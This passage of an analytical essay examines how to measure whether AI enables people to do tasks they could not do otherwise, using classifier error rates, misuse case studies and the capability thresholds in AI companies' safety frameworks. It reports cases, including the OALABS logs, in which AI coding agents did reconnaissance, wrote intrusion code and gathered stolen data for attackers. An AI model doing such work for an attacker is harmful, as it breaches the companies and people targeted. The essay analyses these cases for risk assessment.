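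Anthropic describes the question it put to the model in two ways. The report says it measures whether "users" could have completed the task without Claude, while Anthropic's *Data Documentation* defines the same field as whether "a human" could. For the clerk's file converter, the answer is no under the first and yes under the second, since any programmer could write it. A model that answered about humans in general would miss nearly every enabled user. The results suggest that its answers did take the user's skill into account, because competent programmers could do far more than 82% of the software tasks people bring to a chatbot.

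Neither description mentions a deadline, a chance of success or the help available without AI. The model also has only the user's messages to go on, so it may confuse the clerk with a programmer if the clerk pastes in a technical error message or the programmer asks for a whole program in one sentence. The transcript also doesn't show whether a colleague would have written the converter for the clerk.

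The figures also count conversations, not people. The 12% could come from about one user in eight bringing only infeasible tasks, or from every user bringing an infeasible task in about one of every eight conversations. A single infeasible project might also take up 20 conversations. The index therefore can't show how many people AI has enabled, even if the model judged every conversation correctly.

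It can't show anything about misuse either, since Anthropic removed conversations that its systems had flagged as possible violations of its rules.

Anthropic checked its new classifiers, the models and prompts that sort conversations into categories, by comparing their answers with those of a human researcher who read a small set of transcripts. The transcripts came from users who had given permission by sending feedback. Anthropic revised or dropped classifiers that did badly. It claims only that the remaining ones are "directionally accurate" and says that the transcripts are not fully representative.

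A more basic limit is that this check can't confirm what the user was able to do. The researcher and the model read the same transcript, so they could agree on how to interpret it and both be wrong. Anthropic describes comparisons with outside data only for other measures, such as its time estimates, which correlate with how long software tasks actually took.

A direct check would be to have some users attempt a similar task without AI. An easier one would be to ask users whether they could have done the original task without AI and compare their answers with the classifier's. The June edition of the index adds a user survey, which Anthropic (2026) began because it had little information on Claude's effects outside conversations. People can misjudge their abilities, but they know whether they have written a program before.

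### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of users couldn't do their task alone, and that a classifier flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else.

| Out of 1,000 users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not do the task alone | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Could do the task alone | 95 | 855 | 950 |
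| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The classifier wrongly flags a small fraction of the capable users, but there are so many capable users that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

The classifier also overstates the share of users who needed AI, at 13.5% instead of 5%. Researchers who know its error rates can correct for this, as epidemiologists do when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is:

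true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%. Anthropic's 12% could correspond to very different true shares, depending on the false alarm rate. The next table assumes that the classifier detects 80% of the conversations in which the user truly needed AI.

| False alarm rate | True share who could not do the task alone | Flags that are right |
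|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 100% |
| 4% | 11% | 70% |
| 8% | 6% | 37% |
| 12% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier flagged only 4% of conversations about personal life management, so its false alarm rate for them can't be much above 4%. The rate may be higher for software, where a short request reveals less about the user's skill. Different error rates could therefore explain part of the gap between the two types of request.

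Searching for people who have gained a dangerous ability is much harder because they are rare. If ten of 100,000 users had gained one, the classifier in the example would catch eight of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the 5% example, two such classifiers would both flag 32 people who needed AI and about ten who didn't, so 77% of the people flagged by both would have needed AI. But two models that read the same transcript will often make the same mistake. An investigator who can look into a person's training, earlier conduct and other accounts is a better second check, although nobody could investigate 10,000 people this way.

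### Evidence from a single attack

For one attacker, the question is how likely it is that this person would have failed without AI, which is the probability of necessity applied to an individual. Five kinds of evidence help to answer it:

- **The person's earlier record.** Someone who carried out similar attacks before using AI was already able to. A clean record is weaker evidence, because earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.
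- **The source of each technical step.** A person who corrects the AI's mistakes or suggests a better method has some skill. One who supplies only the goal may have none, or may simply be saving time.
- **What happened when the AI failed.** This is the closest thing to seeing the person work without it. Someone who finishes the step by hand was able to do that step.
- **A mismatch between the attack and the attacker's other conduct.** Expert code from someone who makes elementary mistakes elsewhere suggests that the skill was borrowed.
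- **Rival explanations.** The attacker may have bought tools, had an accomplice or chosen targets that almost anyone could have broken into.

Investigators can rarely apply all five, because most victims see only the attack and not the attacker's conversation with the AI. In one exception, which came to light in June 2026, an apparently low-skilled attacker used AI agents to breach at least 14 companies. The security research group OALABS reports in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* that he was running the agents on a server he had taken over. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's files and passed them to OALABS. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with agents, mostly Claude Code.

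The strongest evidence that the agent enabled the attacker is how little he contributed. Help Net Security gives "recon this" as an example of his instructions. In many cases, the agent worked out how to get in, wrote the necessary code and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical skill he seemed to lack. An expert in a hurry might write equally vague instructions, but would probably correct the agent occasionally over hundreds of sessions.

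The attacker's earlier record is difficult to reconstruct because the logs contain two people's work. He had copied the Claude installation from a software developer whose machine was compromised in February 2026, and the early sessions are the developer's own work on websites. Someone who assumed the whole history belonged to one person could wrongly conclude that AI had turned a web developer into a criminal. The attacker's files also held other stolen installations, so this was probably not his first intrusion. That doesn't show he could manage without AI, since he or someone else had used Claude in the February intrusion too.

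The agents seldom refused his requests, so the logs contain few cases where he had to continue without their help. This leaves a gap in what would otherwise be the best evidence.

His other conduct does suggest inexperience. He asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to it. But this evidence is weaker than it seems. If 80% of beginners and 40% of experienced attackers gave themselves away like this, someone who had thought the two equally likely should become only 67% confident that he was a beginner:

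0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

OALABS also has the logs only because the attacker kept them on a server that belonged to someone else. Investigators mostly recover the logs of careless people, whether skilled or not, so carelessness is weaker evidence of low skill in these cases than it would be in a random sample of attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who ran a large automated system for collecting other people's login details, yet exposed the address of one of the servers involved.

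Something other than the agent's help might explain the breaches. At least some of the code it wrote targeted flaws that were already public, so a beginner might have broken into some of the same companies with a ready-made tool. It also matters how many companies he tried, since 14 breaches out of 20 attempts would be impressive, but 14 out of 5,000 might only show that a few companies had neglected their updates. An accomplice who advised him elsewhere would not appear in the logs.

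The evidence as a whole makes it likely that AI enabled at least some of the breaches, but it doesn't show that AI enabled him to make money. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth and suggested ways to profit from it, but nothing in the logs confirms that he sold any data or stole any funds. There is therefore no evidence that he completed the task if it is defined as a profitable crime from start to finish.

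### Sellers, extortionists and states

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a malware seller who, in Anthropic's judgement, depended on AI to make the product. If this is right, the seller is an enabled user. The best test would be whether the seller could still repair and update the malware after losing access to Claude. Anthropic can't easily observe this, because a seller who switches to another company's model disappears from Anthropic's records.

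Sales also make it harder to count the people affected. Suppose that 50 people buy malware from someone who could not have made it without AI. None of the buyers could have written it either, and they may not have used AI themselves. A search of AI records would find one enabled user, the seller, and miss the 50 buyers. But many of them might have bought something similar from a programmer who didn't need AI. The new seller adds attackers only by charging less or by serving people whom other sellers turn away.

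The same Anthropic report describes an extortionist who used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. A summary of the attacker's instructions mentions breaking into companies with "supplied access details". An attacker who starts with such details has already completed an early step, perhaps by buying or stealing them. AI may have made the rest of the attack feasible, but its role in the later steps doesn't show whether the attacker could have obtained access without it.

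The share of work that an AI does is also poor evidence by itself that a user was newly enabled. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which Claude Code tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The AI did much of the technical work, as it did in the OALABS case, but Anthropic attributed this campaign, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. A state can hire and train hackers, so the group probably gained speed and scale, whereas the OALABS attacker probably gained an ability he didn't have.

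In a similar case from Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products detected it. Such groups rebuilt their tools before AI too, but more slowly, so AI mainly sped up the work.

These reports were not designed to separate the two effects. Anthropic's misuse report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. None of the three measures whether the person could have carried out the attack before. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse, so they can show that a kind of attack happens but not how common it is.

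### Banned accounts

Larger collections of cases give some idea of trends. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. It also found more people with low or moderate skill using AI during live attacks, not just to prepare for them.

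More enablement would produce this pattern, but so would better detection of serious cases, which Guru and colleagues accept may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and long, ambitious operations probably leave more detail than brief ones. The share of risky accounts would also rise if Anthropic banned fewer minor offenders, even if the number of risky people stayed the same.

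The users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28), so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other components (0.28² ≈ 0.08). If AI gives beginners the abilities of experts, skill should matter less. But Claude rated each person's skill from their prompts and tool use, with the same difficulty as the classifier in the Economic Index. Random errors in those ratings would also weaken the correlation, even if skilled people were much more dangerous.

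A stronger test would check the low-skill ratings that Guru and colleagues gave to accounts against outside information about the people using them. If many of these people turned out to be experienced attackers who write short prompts, the ratings would be of little use for finding enabled users.

### First-time offenders and new kinds of attacker

If AI enables people to commit cyber crime, police should see more offenders with no earlier record. There appear to be no published figures on this for AI-assisted cyber crime.

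Such figures would be difficult to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 people commit their first cyber attack every year and police identify 5% of them, or 50. If better methods raise this rate to 8%, police will identify 80, an increase of 60%, even though the number of attackers hasn't changed. AI could also change the detection rate itself, by making beginners careless or by helping them hide. Comparing crimes in which AI helps a lot with similar crimes in which it helps little would control for some changes in policing, but not for AI's effect on detection.

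A first arrest may also come years after a first offence. For some first-time offenders, the crime is a Cadillac task, which they could have done before AI but didn't think worth the effort, so the number of first-time offenders doesn't measure how many people AI enabled.

Another possible signal is a new kind of attacker. Anthropic's misuse report covers several criminals, a state operator and a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI, each of whom sustained attacks on many victims. The company judges that a year earlier these campaigns would have needed many skilled people. If so, individuals can now use AI to do what only organisations could do before. The evidence is Anthropic's own assessment of how many people the work used to take, and one well-documented case of a lone attacker running a similar campaign before AI would weaken it considerably.

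AI assistance also makes new attackers harder to recognise. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-resourced group, but Anthropic warns that this is no longer reliable. They could now mistake a beginner with a capable agent for a state-backed team. If they kept using the old rule, they would misclassify some newly enabled attackers and undercount them.

All these signals also depend on attacks happening often enough for a change in their number to be noticeable. Cyber attacks do, but successful biological attacks are so rare that a change might not be visible for decades. The number of people able to carry out a biological attack could therefore rise greatly without any incidents occurring.

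### Linking AI records to attacks

AI companies see the conversations, while victims and police see the attacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and the security teams that track attackers combine the two in a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity.

Such a database could help estimate how many attackers nobody has identified. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Similarly, suppose that AI companies ban 200 attackers in a year, investigators identify 150 from the attacks themselves, and 30 people are on both lists. The companies have found 30 of the investigators' 150, or a fifth. If they have found a fifth of all attackers, the total is about 1,000:

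200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

This estimate works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. If the companies pass names to the police, the overlap might double to 60, and the estimate would fall to 500 even though the number of attackers hadn't changed. The database would therefore need to record how investigators first heard of each person.

A correlation between AI use and attacks would not establish enablement, because skilled attackers use AI too. To help establish it, the database would need to include the attacker's earlier record, the source of each technical step and what happened when the AI failed. It would also need to include attacks carried out without AI, so that researchers could tell whether low-skilled attackers are more common among AI users than among attackers in general.

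The largest gap in company records comes from people who run open-weight models on their own computers, since no company sees their conversations. OALABS points out that the attacks it studied, which relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, could probably be repeated with less restricted models. If companies get better at detecting misuse, some attackers will presumably switch to such models. The number of banned accounts could then fall while the number of enabled attackers rises.

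Logs from attackers' own machines could in principle cover these people, but the way researchers find such logs affects which models they see. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on logs that hackers accidentally exposed online and that the security company Cisco's Talos group collected. The hackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models. However, Cisco Talos describes looking for the prompt logs that products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave behind. People who run an open model with other software may not leave the same traces, which could partly explain why most of the logs involved closed models.

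Investigators could avoid this bias by starting from attacks rather than AI logs. If they took a random sample of solved cases and searched every seized computer for any AI use, they could estimate what share of attackers used open models, closed models or none. The sample would still leave out everyone who was never caught.

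## Where safety frameworks draw the line

AI companies have to choose safeguards before they release a model, when there are no incidents to study and any trials have probably been small. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a safety framework, a document that sets capability thresholds for adding safeguards or holding a model back. Depending on how a threshold is worded, a model may cross it just by saving attackers time, or only if it lets people do something they couldn't do before.

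### Whose ability, compared with what

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) date from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and the company applied it to a new model in August.

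| Threshold | Whose ability counts | Baseline | Can a speed-up alone cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical training | None stated | Arguably |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Well-resourced teams | Best AI models of 2023 | No |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Probably not |
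| OpenAI, High, cyber | Nobody in particular | Existing bottlenecks | Yes |
| Meta, High, biology and chemistry | Groups at several skill levels | Tools other than general-purpose AI | Yes, for novel biological agents |
| Meta, High, cyber | Nobody in particular | What is feasible without frontier AI | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, general rule for critical levels | Any attacker | Other public models, when deciding on release | Not ruled out |

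OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is close to enablement. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them" to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the philosophy graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study would not qualify. The commentary describes the biology wording as unclear. For one thing, the wording sets no success rate. A model that raised novices' chances from 1% to 3% would assist them, but nearly all would still fail. The next level, Critical, concerns experts and novel threats.

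A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for cyber security by removing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. The threshold doesn't specify what kind of person the model must help, so a model that let one expert crew attack ten times as many companies could cross it, even if no beginner could use the model.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. A model that halved the time needed by a graduate who could already do this would arguably have helped significantly. But few graduates could do it alone, so most help would presumably make an infeasible task feasible. Accordingly, in its system card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic assessed uplift for people who "otherwise lack the ability".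 When it assessed the more capable Claude Mythos 5 against CB-1, however, Anthropic also cited information that would save even experts substantial time. Experts are outside the group that CB-1 describes, and saving them time suggests that the information is good, but not that a beginner could use it.

CB-2 is a stricter test. The model must "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs could finish a project that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Merely speeding up a team that already has such a specialist doesn't count.

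Meta's earlier framework defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and it assigned significant uplift short of that to a lower level. Under the current version, a model reaches the High level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. The "uniquely enable" test remains only as one way to reach the Critical level, and it applies only to risks that safeguards can't reduce.

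Meta's current text also counts some speed-ups as enablement. An outcome is in scope only if it is "net new", meaning that it can't currently happen as described without general-purpose AI. The description can include the cost. If a crew could already break into a certain kind of company for £100,000 and AI reduces the cost to £1,000, then a break-in for £1,000 is net new. This is consistent with defining infeasibility by a person's resources, and it requires someone to choose the cost figure.

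Meta's first cyber test doesn't involve people at all. A model stays at the lowest risk level if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each. If it had the same independent chance on every attempt, a success rate of only 13% per attempt would be enough to reach 75%:

1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75

A low bar makes sense for a first screen, because a model that reaches it gets only a provisional High rating and then faces harder tests. In those tests, a model counts as High if, for example, it completes one realistic attack on a company-sized network without setting off an alert. Like other benchmarks, these tests leave out the user.

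Google DeepMind defines a critical level as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. This general definition doesn't distinguish between helping beginners and helping experts, or between giving people new abilities and speeding up their work. In April 2026, the company added "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks, including some from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

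### One model, four wordings

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, because it is too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. But Anthropic also concluded that the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". The table applies four wordings to that description, and only the first verdict is Anthropic's own.

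| Wording | Verdict on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic since May 2026: substitutes for scarce expertise | Not crossed |
| Anthropic in February 2026: "significantly help" attackers cause harm "far beyond" COVID-19 | Enough help, but the scale of harm is unclear |
| Meta now: a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" a novel biological agent | Probably crossed |
| Meta before: "uniquely enable" a scenario | Crossed only if the teams would have failed without it |

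The second wording comes from the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) replaced it in May, shortly before publishing the Mythos 5 system card, to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording made the threshold harder to meet by raising the amount of help a model has to give, but also easier to meet by lowering the harm from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. The second change counts against the suspicion a critic might have that the company moved the threshold to keep its new model below it.

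CB-2 can also exclude models that enable a team in the sense used so far. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success by its deadline with 2023 tools, 6% with a new model and 30% with a world-leading specialist. If the feasibility level is 5%, the model makes the project feasible and triples the expected number of successes. But it adds only 4 percentage points, whereas the specialist would add 28, so it doesn't substitute for one.

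### Many beginners or a few experts

The case for worrying most about enablement rests on how many people AI could make capable of an attack. The following example and the table use invented figures. Suppose that 20,000 people have the training to carry out a certain attack and that one in 10,000 of them would try, which makes two attackers. An AI system then enables 1% of ten million science graduates. That adds 100,000 capable people and, if they are equally likely to try, ten attackers. The table compares these ten with the two experts, whom AI could instead make twice as fast.

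| | Attackers | Attempts per year | Chance of success per attempt | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 2 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Experts working twice as fast | 2 | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Newly able people | 10 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |

Enabling newcomers adds more successes a year (1.0) than speeding up experts does (0.4), even though each newcomer's attempt is only half as likely to succeed as an expert's.

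This conclusion depends heavily on how many of the newly able people would try. If only one in 100,000 did, there would be one new attacker and 0.1 successes a year, a quarter of what the speed-up adds. The share who try could also be higher than among experts, if long training filters out people who would attack. Nobody has measured this share for catastrophic attacks. Even a quite accurate estimate of how many people a model enables can therefore leave the number of attacks uncertain by a factor of ten.

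People who worry more about speed-ups point to the harm that trained attackers can do. If an expert's success causes ten times as much harm as a beginner's, the additional 0.4 expert successes do as much harm as four beginner successes, while the newly able people add only one. The difference in harm could be much larger than tenfold if experts can build new weapons while beginners can only copy known ones.

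Helping experts work faster increases harm only if time is what limits them. If a government holds back from attacking because it fears retaliation, doubling its scientists' speed won't double its attacks. Experts may also be waiting for materials or have jobs they don't want to lose. Saving time matters more to a criminal group that attacks for profit every week, which is a reason to count speed-ups in cyber security even if they matter less for biological weapons.

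Trained people are also likely to benefit first, because they are missing fewer skills. Suppose a project requires five skills, and a trained scientist lacks one of them while a beginner lacks all five. The next table shows each person's chance of success if AI has the same independent probability of supplying each missing skill.

| Chance that AI replaces a missing skill | Scientist who lacks one | Beginner who lacks five |
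|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |

On these figures, an early model helps the scientist a great deal but is almost useless to the beginner, while a much better model nearly closes the gap between them. Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5 fit the early-model pattern, since people with more expertise benefited more from it.

This is a good argument for watching experts, but the scientist mostly gains a new ability rather than speed. The dispute often combines the question of whether AI helps beginners or experts with the separate question of whether it helps them work faster or do things they couldn't do before. CB-2 concerns experts gaining new abilities. A framework would miss this if it set thresholds only for beginners or treated all help to experts as saved time.

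Whether the threat comes from many beginners or a few experts also affects which safeguards are worth paying for. When Anthropic excluded some kinds of insider from its security standard in May 2025, it argued that the relevant weapons threat involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, who were more likely to get that access through a widely shared way around the safeguards than through theft. Blocking dangerous answers is the natural protection against many beginners. Protecting against a few state-backed experts takes much stronger security, because they could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without the block.

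### Risk added to what already exists

Both sides face the objection that a model's danger depends on what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) makes this argument about open-weight models. It proposes judging them by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as web search.

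Google DeepMind uses a version of this argument when it decides whether a model with dangerous capabilities is safe enough to release. Under its framework, a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. That matters here because a company has an interest in finding that its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

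The argument is sound for a single release but can fail for an industry. Suppose two companies are about to release models that would each give the same 1,000 people a dangerous ability. Each company can correctly claim that its model adds nothing if the other company goes ahead. If both go ahead, the 1,000 people gain the ability, but neither company's marginal risk includes them. A regulator who could stop both releases would prevent all 1,000 cases.

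The existing tools may also become less available. If the other model is closed, its developer can later add safeguards or withdraw it. An open-weight release that adds nothing today could then become the only remaining source of the ability, because nobody can recall its weights.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem of the two companies. Compared with the tools of 2021, each model enables 1,000 people, whichever company releases first. OpenAI's biology threshold and CB-2 use a fixed baseline, and Meta gets a similar result by excluding general-purpose AI from its baseline. But as with trials, a company deciding on a single release also needs the marginal figure. Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to state the remaining risk in absolute terms. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee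 the company must approve the report.

### Deciding without an answer

The Mythos 5 system card shows how Anthropic handles tests that are too small to be conclusive. In one trial, seven PhD chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic considers a plant biology exercise the strongest single sign that the model might be near CB-2. In that exercise, six PhD biologists, including three plant disease specialists, each worked with a skilled language model user on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease.

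Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so luck could easily have hidden a moderate advantage for specialists. Nobody did the task without AI, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

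Graders in the exercise also estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools, whereas the teams finished in 16 hours. With eight-hour days, that is a 36-fold speed-up, although the time without AI is a guess. The specialists could presumably have written such a plan eventually without AI, but the generalists may not have been able to. If so, AI sped up the specialists' work and made the generalists' work possible.

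Anthropic handled its uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. For known weapons, it said it was hard to be fully confident either way, so it treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards, which include automatic filters, rewards for finding weaknesses in them, and protection against theft. For novel weapons, it still judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it added safeguards anyway. The public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, has new filters on advanced biology research, and vetted researchers can apply for fuller access.

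Anthropic's policy for a model that has crossed CB-2 is to extend its existing protections to more uses, and these filters come close to that. The decision on whether the model had crossed the threshold therefore made less difference to the safeguards than it might seem. Anthropic says that once it has the necessary safeguards, it may do a less detailed analysis of whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable for a single release, but it gives the company less reason to run a trial large enough to answer that question.

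Acting before the evidence is clear makes sense when safeguards do little harm compared with the harm they could prevent. Suppose a filter does one unit of harm by delaying research and annoying customers, but would prevent 50 units of expected harm if the model were over the line. The filter would be worth adding whenever the chance of being over the line was above 2%, so a trial that leaves that chance between 10% and 60% is enough to justify it. With Fable 5, the burden falls mainly on legitimate users, because Anthropic prioritized broad coverage over precision so that it could launch the model sooner.

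OpenAI also treated uncertainty as a reason to act when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a company has to show that a model is safe, so a small or inconclusive trial leads to stronger safeguards. If a company instead acts only on proof that a model is dangerous, the same trial leads to no new safeguards, and the company has a commercial incentive to keep its trials small.

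Precaution is harder to justify when the safeguard is expensive. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models over CB-2 with security capable of stopping well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to do so alone. It kept its existing security for Mythos 5, while acknowledging that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unguarded biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this. The verdict on CB-2 still matters here because a clear "yes" would have put much more pressure on the company to pay for stronger security.

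In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, does have CB-1 capabilities. It again placed the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as before.
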